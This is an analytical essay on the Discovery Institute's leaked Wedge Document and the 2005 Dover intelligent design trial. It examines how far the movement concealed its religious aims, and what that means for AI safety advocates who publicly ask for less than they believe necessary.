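# The Wedge Document and the Dover Trial as a Precedent for AI Safety Advocacy

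## Intelligent design, American school law and moderate public framing

The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, wrote the Wedge Document in 1998 as a strategy and fundraising memo. The Institute is the main promoter of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Its fellows present this claim as science, not religion. But the memo listed religious and cultural aims, and after it appeared on the web in February 1999, critics could quote it to challenge the Institute's public position. In 2005 a federal judge cited it in ruling that a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had violated the Constitution by directing biology students to intelligent design.

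The episode is relevant to AI safety advocacy, the public and political work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, because some advocates also ask in public for much less than they think necessary. Whether Dover is a useful precedent for them depends on why the school board lost. The reason may have been the memo, the other evidence at trial, or an unusual branch of American law that lets judges consider a school board's motives.

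### What intelligent design claims

Rob Crowther, of the Institute's Center for Science and Culture, set out the official position in a question-and-answer piece for Baptist Press, a Southern Baptist news service. He wrote that some features of the universe and of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause rather than an undirected process such as natural selection. He added that science cannot identify this cause, and he called the theory "agnostic regarding the source of design". He distinguished it from creationism, which he described as a defence of the literal text of Genesis, usually including the belief that the earth is a few thousand years old. Intelligent design is compatible with change over time, and even with the common ancestry of living things, but it conflicts with the claim that undirected random mutation and natural selection fully explain that change.

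Intelligent design rests mainly on two arguments. Meyer (2012), the philosopher of science who directs the Center, presents both to newspaper readers in *Intelligent Design is not Creationism*. The first concerns the bacterial flagellum, a rotary motor that propels some bacteria. The biochemist Michael Behe says the motor needs about 30 protein parts and fails if any one is missing, a property he calls irreducible complexity. Natural selection preserves only changes that already help the organism. On this argument, most half-built motors would do nothing, so selection would have had nothing to preserve along the way. Meyer then argues from experience that whenever we know how a machine of this kind arose, someone designed it.

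His second argument starts from DNA, which stores the instructions for building proteins in a four-character code. He argues that we trace written texts and software to minds, that no theory of undirected chemistry has explained where the information in the first cell came from, and that a mind is therefore the best explanation.

Biologists answer that the flagellum argument assumes each part was always essential. A part that starts out merely useful can become essential once other parts change, and evolution often works by altering or removing existing parts. Critics also object that both arguments treat a gap in one explanation as evidence for a particular rival.

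Meyer is more open about religion than a reader might expect. He grants that intelligent design "may provide support for theistic belief", but says that critics confuse the evidence for a theory with its implications. He recalls that many astrophysicists first resisted the Big Bang because it seemed to point to a transcendent cause. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a theory does not become false because its supporters like its implications. But the Wedge Document also raised the question of whether supporting theistic belief had been the purpose all along.

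The Institute's demand on schools was also mild. Crowther wrote that states should not require intelligent design but should teach more about evolution, including problems with it that scientists had discussed in peer-reviewed journals.

### How the courts made wording matter

The law partly explains the moderate public framing of intelligent design. The First Amendment forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states, and so to public schools. Over two decades, the courts ruled out successive ways of bringing the biblical account of creation, or the objection to evolution based on it, into the classroom.

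Outright bans on teaching evolution were the first anti-evolution laws to be struck down. In 1928 Arkansas made it unlawful for teachers in state-supported schools and universities to teach that humans evolved from other species. In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, traced the law to the "fundamentalist" fervour of the 1920s and to the Tennessee "monkey law" behind the Scopes trial of 1925. The Arkansas law did not mention Genesis, but the Court struck it down because its history showed an attempt to suppress a theory that contradicted the Bible. According to the summary *Epperson v. Arkansas* by the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, the decision ended the enforcement of such bans and the passage of new ones.

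Opponents of evolution then asked for equal time. *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the Dover ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, recounts what followed. In 1975 a federal appeals court threw out a "balanced treatment" law because it gave the biblical account a preferred place. The next laws required balance between evolution and "creation science", which dropped the open appeal to scripture and claimed scientific evidence for creation. Arkansas passed one, and in *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982) a federal trial judge struck it down. He found that the organizations behind creation science regarded its introduction into public schools as part of their ministry. He also found that creation science rested on a "contrived dualism" that allowed only evolution or Genesis, so that any criticism of evolution counted as evidence for Genesis. He held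 that it was not science because it depended on supernatural intervention, which nobody can test.

*McLean* was a trial court's decision about one state's law. The U.S. Supreme Court set a national rule in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), a case about a Louisiana law. The law did not require schools to teach evolution or creation science, but a school that taught evolution also had to teach creation science. The state said the law's purpose was academic freedom. The Court struck it down 7–2.

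Justice William Brennan's majority opinion compared the law's stated purpose with what it did. Louisiana teachers were already free to teach any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom. It required curriculum guides for creation science but not for evolution, and it let only creation scientists sit on the panel that supplied teaching resources. Brennan also cited the hearings, where the sponsor, Senator Bill Keith, had said he would prefer that schools teach neither theory, and Keith's leading expert had testified that creation science included belief in a supernatural creator. The majority therefore concluded that the law's primary purpose was to advance a religious belief.

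Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, read the same hearings differently. Many witnesses had said that students deserved to hear both sides, and five experts had sworn that teachers could present creation science without referring to religion. He thought the majority had in effect accused the legislators of lying.

Brennan wrote that the ruling did not mean a legislature could never require schools to teach scientific critiques of prevailing theories, and that teaching a variety of scientific theories about human origins might be lawful if the intent was clearly secular. So after 1987, a challenge to evolution could lawfully be taught in public schools only if it was scientific and its backers had a secular aim. This gave anyone who wanted such a challenge taught a strong reason to describe it in those terms, sincerely or not.

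The Dover judge concluded that intelligent design was creationism under a new label, and that its current form dated from after Edwards. Jonathan Witt, in *The Origin of Intelligent Design*, a paper for the Discovery Institute, replies that the idea goes back to Socrates and Plato and that the phrase was in use as an alternative to blind evolution by 1897. Both can be right about the dates, since the age of the phrase does not settle why a movement adopted it when it did.

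### Two tests that let judges look behind a policy

Brennan applied the Lemon test, from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). It required that a law have a secular purpose, that its main effect neither advance nor inhibit religion, and that it not entangle government excessively with religion. A law that failed any one of these requirements was unconstitutional. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required schools to post the Ten Commandments in classrooms. The state said it wanted to teach pupils about a fundamental legal code, but the Court held that the Commandments are a sacred text whatever purpose a legislature states, so the law failed on the first requirement alone.

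Justice Sandra Day O'Connor introduced the endorsement test in 1984 as an interpretation of the Lemon test. It asks what message a reasonable observer who knows a policy's wording, history and community would take from it. In 2000 the Supreme Court applied the test against a school district in Santa Fe, Texas, that sponsored prayers before high school football games and defended its policy as student free speech. The Court presumed that every student understood the policy to be about prayer, and that students who did not share the faith would take it as a sign that they were outsiders.

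This observer is a legal construct who knows more than the average passer-by, and the judge asks what the policy communicates to that observer, regardless of what the officials intended. Public evidence can therefore count against officials who never read it. The Dover board's lawyers objected that its members did not know of the Wedge Document, but the judge rejected this argument.

American judges seldom examine lawmakers' motives when they review ordinary laws, and Scalia's dissent in Edwards explains why. A legislator may vote for a bill because he believes in it, because it brings jobs to his district or because he owes the majority leader a favour. Speeches and committee reports are poor evidence of motive because people can write them for effect. It is also unclear how many legislators must have an improper motive to invalidate a law, for example whether a bill that passes a senate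 by 26 to 25 is void if only one of the 26 wanted solely to advance religion. Scalia counted just three earlier cases in which the Court had invalidated a law for lack of a secular purpose, so close review of purpose was rare even in disputes over religion.

The majority gave two reasons for examining the state's purpose. First, the Constitution forbids the government from promoting religion, so a law's purpose helps determine whether it is constitutional. Courts normally defer to a state's stated purpose, but it must be "sincere and not a sham". Second, children have to attend school and are impressionable, and parents entrust them to schools on the understanding that the classroom will not be used to advance someone else's faith.

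Scalia wrote that no court would strike down a law to feed the hungry because its supporters voted out of religious conviction. On his reading of the cases, a religious motive does not invalidate a law with a secular purpose, but a religious purpose can. This distinction matters for any comparison with other causes. The Supreme Court has since dropped both tests, but they were in force when the Dover judge ruled.

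### Goals left unsaid, said to some, and denied

Outside the courtroom, no fixed rules govern the same suspicion, and critics use words like "hidden agenda" for quite different conduct. Moderate framing means publicly arguing for a limited demand on widely acceptable grounds while also holding a larger or less acceptable goal. For example, a cyclist who wants all cars out of the city centre might ask the council for one bike lane, arguing that it will prevent accidents. This need not be dishonest, since the lane may well prevent accidents and she may care about that too.

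An advocate who wants a cycle lane as a first step toward a larger goal can handle that goal in several ways. She can leave it unsaid and talk to everyone about accidents. She can tell her cycling club that the lane is a first step and tell the council only about accidents, which is two-audience messaging even if anyone can read the club's newsletter. Or she can say no when a councillor asks whether the lane is the start of a ban on cars. A goal is concealed if advocates hold it but deny it or leave it out when addressing the audience they are trying to persuade. Because this definition depends on the audience, a goal can appear in a published book and still be concealed from a school board.

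TalkDesign, a website critical of intelligent design, charged that the movement's advocates often discussed religion before religious audiences and played it down before others. The mathematician William Dembski, one of the movement's leading theorists, answered a related complaint in Counterbalance's *Situating Intelligent Design in the Contemporary Debate*. He wrote that design theorists "have hardly been reticent about their program" and pointed to two books in which he had laid it out. That is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to TalkDesign's complaint that advocates told different audiences different things. Crowther's piece is a small counterexample to that complaint, since he gave Baptist readers the secular version, without naming the designer.

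Denial is harder to judge, because it matters what exactly the person denied. Crowther and Meyer both denied that intelligent design rests on the Bible or on religion. That denial concerns the argument's premises, and someone can make it truthfully while hoping the argument will lead people to God. Denying a religious purpose is different, because that hope may be part of the purpose. The Dover judge found that school board members had lied under oath to hide their religious motives, but that finding did not concern the Institute.

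The harm a leak can do depends on what a group had already said about its goal. If the group had not mentioned the goal, the leak adds a missing fact, and the public case may survive. If it had already told supporters, opponents can compare what it told them with its public case, though both may be sincere. If it had flatly denied the goal, the leak proves that it lied.

AI safety advocates have to choose how openly to state their motives. Their groups range from those that want reporting rules to those that want AI development to stop, and some members think advanced AI will probably kill all or nearly all of humanity. A legislator who finds that far-fetched may still vote for incident reports or security standards, and there are respectable arguments for both based on fraud, cyberattacks or consumer protection. An advocate whose main worry is extinction therefore has a reason to lead with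 fraud, and she may sincerely believe that argument. She can leave extinction out of her testimony, raise it only among people who already share the fear, or assure a senator who asks that the bill has nothing to do with it.

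## What the leaked memo said and how far its goal had been hidden

The Discovery Institute had published a good deal about its aims before the Wedge Document leaked, so what the leak exposed depends on which parts of the memo were new, and to whom.

### How the memo got out

In late January 1999 Matt Duss was working part-time in the mail room of a human-resources firm in downtown Seattle when someone handed him a document to copy. Its pages were stamped "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION", and its cover showed the title *The Wedge* and a pyramid-shaped diagram over a blurred copy of Michelangelo's God giving life to Adam. Duss leafed through the ten or so pages, finished the job and kept a copy. Within a week he had shown it to a friend, Tim Rhodes, who scanned it and posted it on the web on 5 February 1999. Roger Downey told the story seven years later in Seattle Weekly, in an article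 titled *Discovery's Creation*.

The posting had almost no immediate effect. Few people outside Seattle had heard of the Institute, and Downey points out that Google had eight employees at the time. Organized sceptics picked the memo up about a month later. James Still's *Discovery Institute's "Wedge Project" Circulates Online*, an article for the website Internet Infidels, dated the leak to 3 March 1999, and Barbara Forrest's *How Intelligent Design Creationism Is Wedging Its Way* (2001) also gave March. Still and Forrest were probably dating the copy that reached them, not the first posting.

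Still interviewed Jay Richards, the Center's director of program development, who would neither confirm nor deny that the memo was genuine. But he said that it looked like an older summary of the "wedge" programme, that the Center had kept its mission statement and goals on its website since 1996, and that Phillip Johnson had described the general idea in a book. Johnson, a law professor at Berkeley, led the movement and advised the Center.

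Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, tried to authenticate the memo from other evidence. She found pages on the Institute's website, apparently from the Center's early days, whose wording exactly matched the memo's introduction. By the end of 2002, Stephen Meyer, the Center's director, had admitted that the memo was genuine.

The Discovery Institute later published the whole text with a commentary, *The "Wedge Document": "So What?"*, which it wrote when the memo was, by its own count, nearly five years old. In it, the Institute mocked Forrest for treating the memo's authenticity as an open question when "all she had to do was ask". But when Richards spoke to Still, he had passed up the chance to settle the matter.

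A smaller dispute about authorship lasted until 2006. Downey wrote that the Institute's people professed no knowledge of the memo's origins. Robert Crowther, the Center's director of communications, protested in a letter to Seattle Weekly that they had never professed ignorance of the memo, which had been on their website for years. Downey replied that he had meant ignorance of its origins and authorship. The Institute had the stronger case on origins, because its commentary calls the memo an early fundraising proposal for its own Center, though it does not name the writer. Readers could by then compare versions because the newspaper had put scans of the original online, as The Panda's Thumb noted in *The True History of the Wedge* (2006). Downey's article quotes a line about materialism's "damning" cultural legacies, but that word is not in the memo.

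### What the Center planned

The Wedge Document claims that Western civilization rests on the idea that God made human beings in his own image, and that this idea influenced most of the West's achievements, including democracy, human rights and free enterprise. According to the memo, Darwin, Marx and Freud then portrayed people as animals or machines. The memo blames the resulting "materialism", the view that reality consists of matter and energy alone, for moral relativism, for a legal and welfare system that treats everyone as a victim, and for coercive governments that promised heaven on earth. It says the Center "seeks nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies".

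The Wedge Document takes its name from its strategy. It compares materialist science to a giant tree whose trunk a small wedge can split if driven in at the weakest points. Johnson's attack on Darwinism in 1991 was the thin edge, followed by Michael Behe's 1996 book on the flagellum and similar cell structures. Under this plan, intelligent design would broaden the wedge by offering a positive alternative, and replace the materialist worldview with "a science consonant with Christian and theistic convictions".

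The Wedge Document set two "governing goals": to defeat scientific materialism and its moral, cultural and political legacies, and to replace materialistic explanations with "the theistic understanding" that God created nature and humanity. This passage matters most for the Institute's later reputation, because a school board or newspaper reader who had heard only that intelligent design was a scientific theory would not have guessed these goals.

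The plan had three overlapping phases. Phase I covered research, writing and publication, and would pay for individual fellowships, a palaeontology programme under the biologist Paul Chien and a molecular biology programme under Douglas Axe. The Wedge Document called this phase the "essential component" and said that without solid scholarship the project would be "just another attempt to indoctrinate instead of persuade".

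Phase II was publicity. The Center would court journalists, talk-show hosts, congressional staff and heads of seminaries, place opinion pieces and help produce a public-television documentary. It would rely on the contacts of Bruce Chapman, the Institute's president, who had run the Census Bureau and worked in the Reagan White House. It would also build a popular base among "our natural constituency, namely, Christians", chiefly through seminars in apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. These would give believers new scientific evidence for their faith.

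In Phase III, the Center planned to confront defenders of materialist science at academic conferences, then turn to the social sciences and humanities. It also planned to seek "possible legal assistance" if schools resisted adding design theory to their science curricula. It expected to finish much of the first two phases between 1999 and 2003.

The Wedge Document set a five-year goal of making intelligent design an accepted alternative in the sciences, with research under way. Its twenty-year goals were for intelligent design to become the dominant perspective in science and to "permeate our religious, cultural, moral and political life". Even the five-year objectives went well beyond biology. They included major denominations repudiating Darwinism, polls on sexuality, abortion and belief in God shifting toward the movement's views, and legal reformers basing bills on design theory.

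### How much of the plan the Center had carried out by 2003

Several objectives included numbers and could be checked, but no neutral party seems to have done so at the time. The Discovery Institute wrote that it had reached or exceeded many of the goals and missed some, but did not say which. Downey thought much of the plan had come true by the end of the five years. In 2014, fifteen years after the leak, Josh Rosenau, an opponent at the National Center for Science Education, went through the objectives one by one in *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* and found that almost nothing had been achieved by then.

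| Objective for 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A major public debate with "Darwinists" | Widespread debate, according to Seattle Weekly; NCSE concedes staged events but no grand debate |
| Thirty books on design and its cultural implications | Dozens of books on non-Darwinian theory, according to Seattle Weekly; NCSE doubts that enough of them dealt with cultural implications |
| One hundred scientific, academic and technical articles by fellows | About 75 items on the Center's own list in 2014, by the count of NCSE |
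| Newsmagazine covers, a fair television programme, friendly columns | Largely met, according to Seattle Weekly; NCSE grants the covers but not the friendliness |
| Ten states to include design theory in science curricula | Officials in ten states were considering some of the Center's proposals, according to Seattle Weekly; no state's standards covered it in 2014, according to NCSE |
| Two universities where design was the dominant view | None, according to NCSE |

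The articles are harder to score than the table suggests. The Wedge Document called for a hundred articles by fellows but didn't require them to support intelligent design, and the Discovery Institute's own progress report took credit for fellows' work in *Nature* and other leading journals. The fellows may well have reached a hundred if all their articles count, but they fell far short if only peer-reviewed work in favour of intelligent design does. Crowther, writing to Seattle Weekly in 2006 to correct the judge in the Dover case, claimed "at least seven" such articles.

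Forrest had looked for this research in 2000. She searched scientific databases for Chien, who was in charge of palaeontology in the memo's plan, and found up to 45 articles, none of them about intelligent design or the Chinese fossils he was supposed to be studying. Chien had told an interviewer in 1997 that he did not aim to become a palaeontologist and was more interested in "working on the popular level". She also found ten articles by Behe in scientific journals, but nothing on intelligent design apart from short letters. She cites an earlier survey by George Gilchrist that found no biological research using the theory.

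Phase I was not a pretence. The Institute said that research fellowships took the largest share of the Center's budget, and Forrest records more than $270,000 in research grants in the first year. Recipients could also use some of the shorter grants to promote books, which blurred the line between research and publicity. In 1999 Still argued that scientists cannot promise results within five years, and that a publicity campaign on the same timetable would press them to reach conclusions early. In a follow-up for Internet Infidels, *The Wedge Strategy Three Years Later*, he found that the publicity had run ahead of the research. Rosenau quoted the memo's line about indoctrination and said the Center had failed its own test.

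### The Institute's defence

In its commentary, the Discovery Institute played down the memo as an old fundraising proposal that had become "a kind of intellectual urban legend". It wrote that much of the text was already public and that nobody should be shocked that many of the Center's fellows believed in God.

The fundraising label is plausible. Forrest reports that the Center's donors were giving more around the time of the memo. In autumn 1998 Fieldstead and Company, run by the Christian philanthropist Howard Ahmanson, raised its grant to $300,000 a year. The Maclellan Foundation gave $400,000 for 1999 and the Stewardship Foundation $200,000 a year. All three had Christian roots, so a proposal written for them would naturally dwell on God. Fundraisers also tend to promise more than they can deliver, which could explain the twenty-year goals.

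But the label helps the Institute only if it did not fully mean what it wrote. In the commentary, the Institute quoted the memo's "major points and offending passages" and said that it still affirmed them all, so it could no longer explain away the religious aim as salesmanship.

The reply discussed only six of the offending passages. It defended the passage about God's image as true history, and the one about Darwin, Marx and Freud by calling their theories false and harmful. It described the "overthrow" of materialism as a change of outlook to be won by research and argument. It did not comment on the governing goal of replacing materialistic explanations with a theistic understanding of nature, the apologetics seminars, the ten states or the possible legal action, though all of these appear in the full text at the back.

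One of the six quotations also differs from that text. In the commentary, the *Center* wants to replace the materialist worldview with a science consonant with Christian convictions. The memo's sentence begins "Design theory promises to reverse the stifling dominance of the materialist worldview" and then describes the same replacement. The slip may be innocent, but it matters because a think tank may have religious hopes alongside a scientific theory, whereas the original sentence assigns the religious task to the theory itself.

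The claim that the text was already public is largely true of the introduction, and the best evidence comes from Forrest, who used the matching web pages to prove the memo genuine. The Institute's commentary adds that the Center's first statement of purpose, which it had featured on its website, mentioned challenging materialism and its cultural legacies. Anyone who had read those pages in the late 1990s would have known that the Center wanted to change the culture and had "a broadly theistic understanding of nature" in mind. But the pages were no longer accessible when Forrest wrote, so a reader looking for them in 2000 might not have found them.

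There is less evidence that the operational part was public. Forrest could match only the introduction to the website. She acknowledged that Johnson had talked openly about the strategy but said he had not spelled out its logistics. The stamps on the cover also show that somebody at the Institute, or acting for it, wanted this version kept private. The leak therefore mainly gave people one short document they could quote that covered the religious purpose, the timetable, the target audiences and the schools.

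The Institute's most serious argument is that motives do not bear on evidence. Richard Dawkins praised Darwin's theory for making it possible to be an intellectually fulfilled atheist, but that does not refute the theory. The Institute argued that critics must likewise answer the case for design, whatever its proponents hope it will lead to. This is Meyer's point about implications again, and it is correct when the question is whether intelligent design is true.

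It does not settle what a public school may do, because American courts of the time considered purpose as well as truth. It also does not answer a complaint about candour, since someone deciding whether to trust an advocacy group may reasonably want to know what the group is trying to achieve. The Institute also broke its own rule in the same commentary when it attributed its critics' interest in the memo to "a deep intellectual insecurity", which is a claim about motives.

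### What Johnson told religious readers

The best evidence that the religious goal was no secret is that Phillip Johnson repeatedly explained it to Christian audiences in print, before and after the leak.

In November 1996 Phillip Johnson told the evangelical magazine *World* that the dispute over Darwinism was about religion and philosophy and had never really been about science. In 1997 he published *Defeating Darwinism by Opening Minds*, which has a chapter on the wedge. Forrest quotes him as writing there that "we should affirm the reality of God by challenging the domination of materialism". In a talk on how to win the evolution debate at a 1999 conference called Reclaiming America for Christ, he said that Darwinian evolution contradicts every word of the Bible, not just Genesis. He added that when he preached, he started with the opening of John's Gospel.

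He was just as open about keeping the Bible out of the public argument. Forrest quotes his advice from 1996, when the movement was working out its strategy, to set biblical issues aside for the present. Raising them, he said, would revive the stereotype of *Inherit the Wind*, the play based on the Scopes trial, and close people's minds. In the July–August 1999 issue of *Touchstone*, a Christian magazine, he wrote that the first task was "to get the Bible out of the discussion", and that biblical questions would come later, once people had separated materialist prejudice from scientific fact. He told the same magazine in 2002 that the argument had to take a form that would get a hearing in secular universities and unite religious dissenters. In 2004 a Canadian evangelical website quoted him as saying that the strategy was to "change the subject a bit" so as to bring intelligent design, "which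 really means the reality of God", into universities and schools.

Opponents made some of this sound worse. In the best-known summary of the strategy, people move from doubts about Darwin to the truth of the Bible, then to "the question of sin" and finally to Jesus. Rob Boston wrote it, describing Johnson's view, in the April 1999 issue of *Church & State*, the magazine of Americans United for Separation of Church and State, which later helped to represent the Dover parents. Johnson's own articles are clear enough and are better evidence.

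His advice can be read charitably. An advocate who believes the scientific case stands on its own has good reason to keep scripture out of it. Johnson also said in 1996 that he did not want to threaten the freedom of scientific inquiry, or seem to, and he recommended waiting for a better theory before worrying whether it agreed with the Bible. The remark quoted in 2004 is harder to read this way. If by "intelligent design" he really meant the reality of God, then the wording he proposed for schools and universities left that meaning out.

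The Institute could not easily disown Johnson. He was the Center's adviser, the Wedge Document described his first book as the start of the strategy, and the commentary cites his *The Wedge of Truth* (2000) as proof that there was nothing to hide. William Dembski, a senior figure at the Center, also spoke this way. He wrote in the same 1999 issue of *Touchstone* that intelligent design was the theology of John's Gospel "restated in the idiom of information theory".

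### The Trojan horse

Forrest and the developmental biologist Paul Gross expanded her chapter into a book, *Creationism's Trojan Horse* (2004), and Forrest later testified at the Dover trial. Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005) called the memo the basis of the book. Forrest and Gross argue that the movement's conferences, books, press campaigns and school politics followed a plan drawn up by a small group around Johnson and the Institute, and that the plan's purpose was religious, although the movement presented its work as science.

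Forrest argued in her 2001 chapter that the Center's activities would show the agenda even if the leaked memo were a forgery. She traced the movement to Johnson's conversion to Christianity at 38, after a divorce, and to his decision some years later to challenge Darwinism. She followed the same core of people from a conference in 1992 to the founding of the Center in 1996. She then compared their activities with the memo's list and found examples under nearly every heading except research. Most of her sources were the movement's own publications and friendly interviews in the Christian press.

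This makes her conclusion about religious purpose hard to refute, but it also weakens the Trojan horse comparison, because the movement had described its aims in a published book. In its reply, the Discovery Institute accused Forrest and others of inventing the secrecy and pointed to the conferences, articles and brochures in which it had discussed the strategy. This is a mostly persuasive answer to the claim that the plan was secret. The comparison still holds for people outside the movement's audience, such as school board members who did not read *Touchstone*.

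The Institute was also right that some critics had gone too far in accusing it of planning a theocracy. It answered that its chairman at the time was Jewish, that his successor called himself "not religious", and that it supported the separation of church and state. The memo praises representative democracy and contains no proposal for religious government. It does call for design theory to permeate political life and supply a basis for legislation, so the Institute's description of a purely intellectual "overthrow" is too modest. But the plan was to achieve this by persuading people.

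### What schools and reporters heard

The Institute's message to the general public was narrower, and it narrowed further over time. Downey writes that the Center stopped asking schools to replace Darwinism, or even to teach intelligent design, and settled on the slogan "teach the controversy". It dropped the word "renewal" from its name. According to Rosenau, it also replaced Michelangelo's God in its logo, first with a picture of God creating DNA and then with a nebula.

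Chapman explained the reasoning behind this in National Catholic Register's *Creationists Hijack Intelligent Design*. He said faith should inform public values, "but we have to argue public policy in secular terms", and gave the example of opposing abortion on health grounds. Religious citizens in a mixed society often do this, and Chapman said so openly to a Catholic newspaper, but it still means presenting the same position differently to two audiences.

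The record shows that the Institute told its supporters openly about its religious goal but said little about it to the public, and to that extent it concealed the goal from school boards and newspaper readers. The record does not show the Institute flatly denying the goal. When critics pressed the point about belief in God, it answered "So what?" Its spokesmen's denials concerned the theory's premises and any plan to impose a religious agenda on science.

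The Institute's account of its aims for schools is less defensible. Mark Ryland spoke for it at a public discussion on 21 October 2005, during the Dover trial, and the forum thread *20 Years Ago, the Intelligent Design Movement's "Wedge Document" Was Exposed* reproduces part of the transcript. He said the Institute "never set out to have a school board, schools, get into this issue", had never encouraged anyone to do so, and always told people who asked not to teach intelligent design. Richard Thompson, whose law centre was defending the Dover board, responded at once by bringing up Meyer.

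Ryland's advice against teaching intelligent design fits what the Institute was saying by then, since its fellows had warned that the Dover policy went too far. But his public denial that the Institute had promoted such teaching is hard to defend, because the leaked memo contradicted it. The memo set a goal of having ten states include design theory in their science curricula by 2003 and raised the possibility of legal action if schools resisted. Forrest had also quoted a legal guidebook in which the Institute argued for teaching intelligent design in public schools.

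## What the Dover trial proved, and with which evidence

The Dover school board had adopted the policy a year before Ryland disowned it. Dover is a small district in York County, Pennsylvania, with about 3,700 pupils. On 18 October 2004 its board voted 6–3 to make biology students "aware of gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. The board also named *Of Pandas and People*, a textbook that argues for intelligent design, as a reference book for the course.

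A month later the district announced that teachers would read a statement to ninth-graders. Students would hear that state standards required them to learn Darwin's theory and take a test on it, that the theory was "not a fact", and that it had gaps "for which there is no evidence". They would also hear that intelligent design was an explanation that differed from Darwin's, and that they could consult *Pandas* if they were interested. The assistant superintendent, Baksa, had written a milder draft that called evolution the "dominant scientific theory" and said there was "yet" no evidence to fill the gaps, but the board cut both the phrase and the word "yet".

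The biology teachers refused to read the statement because they thought it would mislead pupils into thinking intelligent design was science. In January 2005, administrators read it in the classrooms instead and said the teachers would not answer questions about it.

Eleven parents had sued on 14 December 2004. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Americans United helped represent them, and Richard Thompson's Thomas More Law Center defended the board. Judge John E. Jones III of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania heard the case without a jury over 21 days between 26 September and 4 November 2005. On 20 December he struck down the policy in a 139-page opinion and permanently barred the district from keeping it.

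Jones had to decide what the board's purpose was, and he also chose to decide what intelligent design is. He judged the board's purpose almost entirely from its members' words and conduct. On intelligent design, he relied on the drafts of *Pandas*, the writings of the movement's leaders, expert testimony and the Wedge Document, which mattered much less to the outcome than its fame suggests.

### The textbook drafts

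Jones called the history of *Pandas* "likely the strongest evidence" that intelligent design is a form of creationism. The book's publisher, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, described itself as a Christian organization in its tax filings. The parents' lawyers subpoenaed drafts of the book and gave them to Barbara Forrest, their expert on the intelligent design movement's history.

In *Supplement to Expert Witness Report*, Forrest (2005) traces the drafts to a 1983 manuscript called *Creation Biology Textbook Supplement*. The publisher retitled it *Biology and Creation* in 1986, *Biology and Origins* in 1987, and *Of Pandas and People* later that year. Wesley Elsberry of the National Center for Science Education wrote a program that searched the versions for matching runs of ten or more words, and it found long stretches in common. A 1983 passage accusing biologists of circular reasoning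 about similar body structures is almost word for word the same in the 1993 edition that Dover used.

Most of the versions also share one definition, which describes forms of life that "began abruptly", with fins, feathers and other features already in place. The names for the theory and for whoever was responsible changed between versions.

| Version | Term defined | Who or what began life |
|---|---|---|
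| *Biology and Creation* (1986) | Creation | "an intelligent creator" |
| *Biology and Origins* (1987) | Creation | "an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People*, 1987 draft | Creation | "an intelligent Creator" |
| *Of Pandas and People*, 1993 edition | Intelligent design | "an intelligent agency" |

Jones accepted that "creation" and related words had appeared about 150 times and that the publisher had systematically replaced them with "intelligent design". He dated the change to 1987, shortly after the Supreme Court barred creation science from public schools in *Edwards*. In one later draft from that year, someone changing "creationists" to "design proponents" left both ends of the old word in place, producing "cdesign proponentsists". Jones did not mention this slip, although it has become the best-known evidence of the change.

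Jon Buell, the publisher's president, testified that "creation" was only a "placeholder" in an early version. Forrest answered that the same drafts used "creation" and "intelligent design" side by side, as synonyms. She also found a reviewer's note in the margin of the 1983 manuscript, beside a passage offering a "perfectly reasonable alternative" to common ancestry. The reviewer suggested adding the word "creationist" to tell readers which alternative this was. Dean Kenyon, one of the book's two authors, had also defended creation science in a sworn statement in the *Edwards* litigation.

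The publisher argued that by dropping the word it had rejected creationism. Jones replied that the content had not changed with the word. Michael Behe, the board's lead expert, said that the definition merely described how fossils appear in the record, but the definition is about how life began, and Jones found his reading illogical. Forrest's evidence also bears on Jonathan Witt's argument that the phrase "intelligent design" is much older than *Edwards*. The 1983 manuscript does use the phrase, but it says that "creationists" regard water as a major example of intelligent design.

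The defence had a better argument, that the word "creationism" covers only people who believe in Genesis, a young earth and a worldwide flood. Forrest agreed in court that intelligent design requires none of these beliefs, and the 1986 draft already favoured an old earth and acknowledged problems with the flood theory. So if creationism means reading Genesis literally, *Pandas* was not straightforwardly creationist even before the change of wording. But in *Edwards* the Supreme Court had objected to teaching belief in a supernatural creator as science, whatever the age of the earth, and *Pandas* kept that belief. One of the board's own experts, the sociologist Steve Fuller, had also said before the trial that intelligent design was a modern form of creationism.

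None of this came from the Discovery Institute. The publisher changed the wording about nine years before the Institute founded its Center, and the drafts would have been just as damaging if Matt Duss had never copied the memo. The drafts show how one publisher changed its language, and Jones used them to characterize a whole movement. That was reasonable for Dover, because the board had chosen *Pandas* as its guide to intelligent design and presented it as representative, and the parents' experts agreed that it was. The book and the Center also shared some people. Nancy Pearcey, who contributed to *Pandas*, was a long-time fellow of the Center, and Behe wrote a section of the book. But Behe testified that he disagreed with some of its language, including its definition of intelligent design, so the drafts are weaker evidence of what he believed.

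### What the board members said and what they hid

Jones spent almost forty pages on the board. Alan Bonsell joined it only weeks before a retreat in January 2002, where the superintendent recorded in his notes that creationism was Bonsell's top issue and school prayer his second. Bonsell raised creationism again at the next retreat, in March 2003. According to a former board member's notes, he wanted it to have equal time with evolution in biology.

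William Buckingham, whom Bonsell appointed to chair the curriculum committee, opposed the standard biology textbook because it was "laced with Darwinism". At a public meeting in June 2004 he said that someone had died on a cross two thousand years ago, and asked whether anyone could take a stand for him. His wife read from Genesis during public comment, and he and another board member said "amen". A teacher testified that Buckingham spoke of watching a pupils' mural about evolution burn. He refused to support buying the biology book unless the teachers promised that no such mural would go up again.

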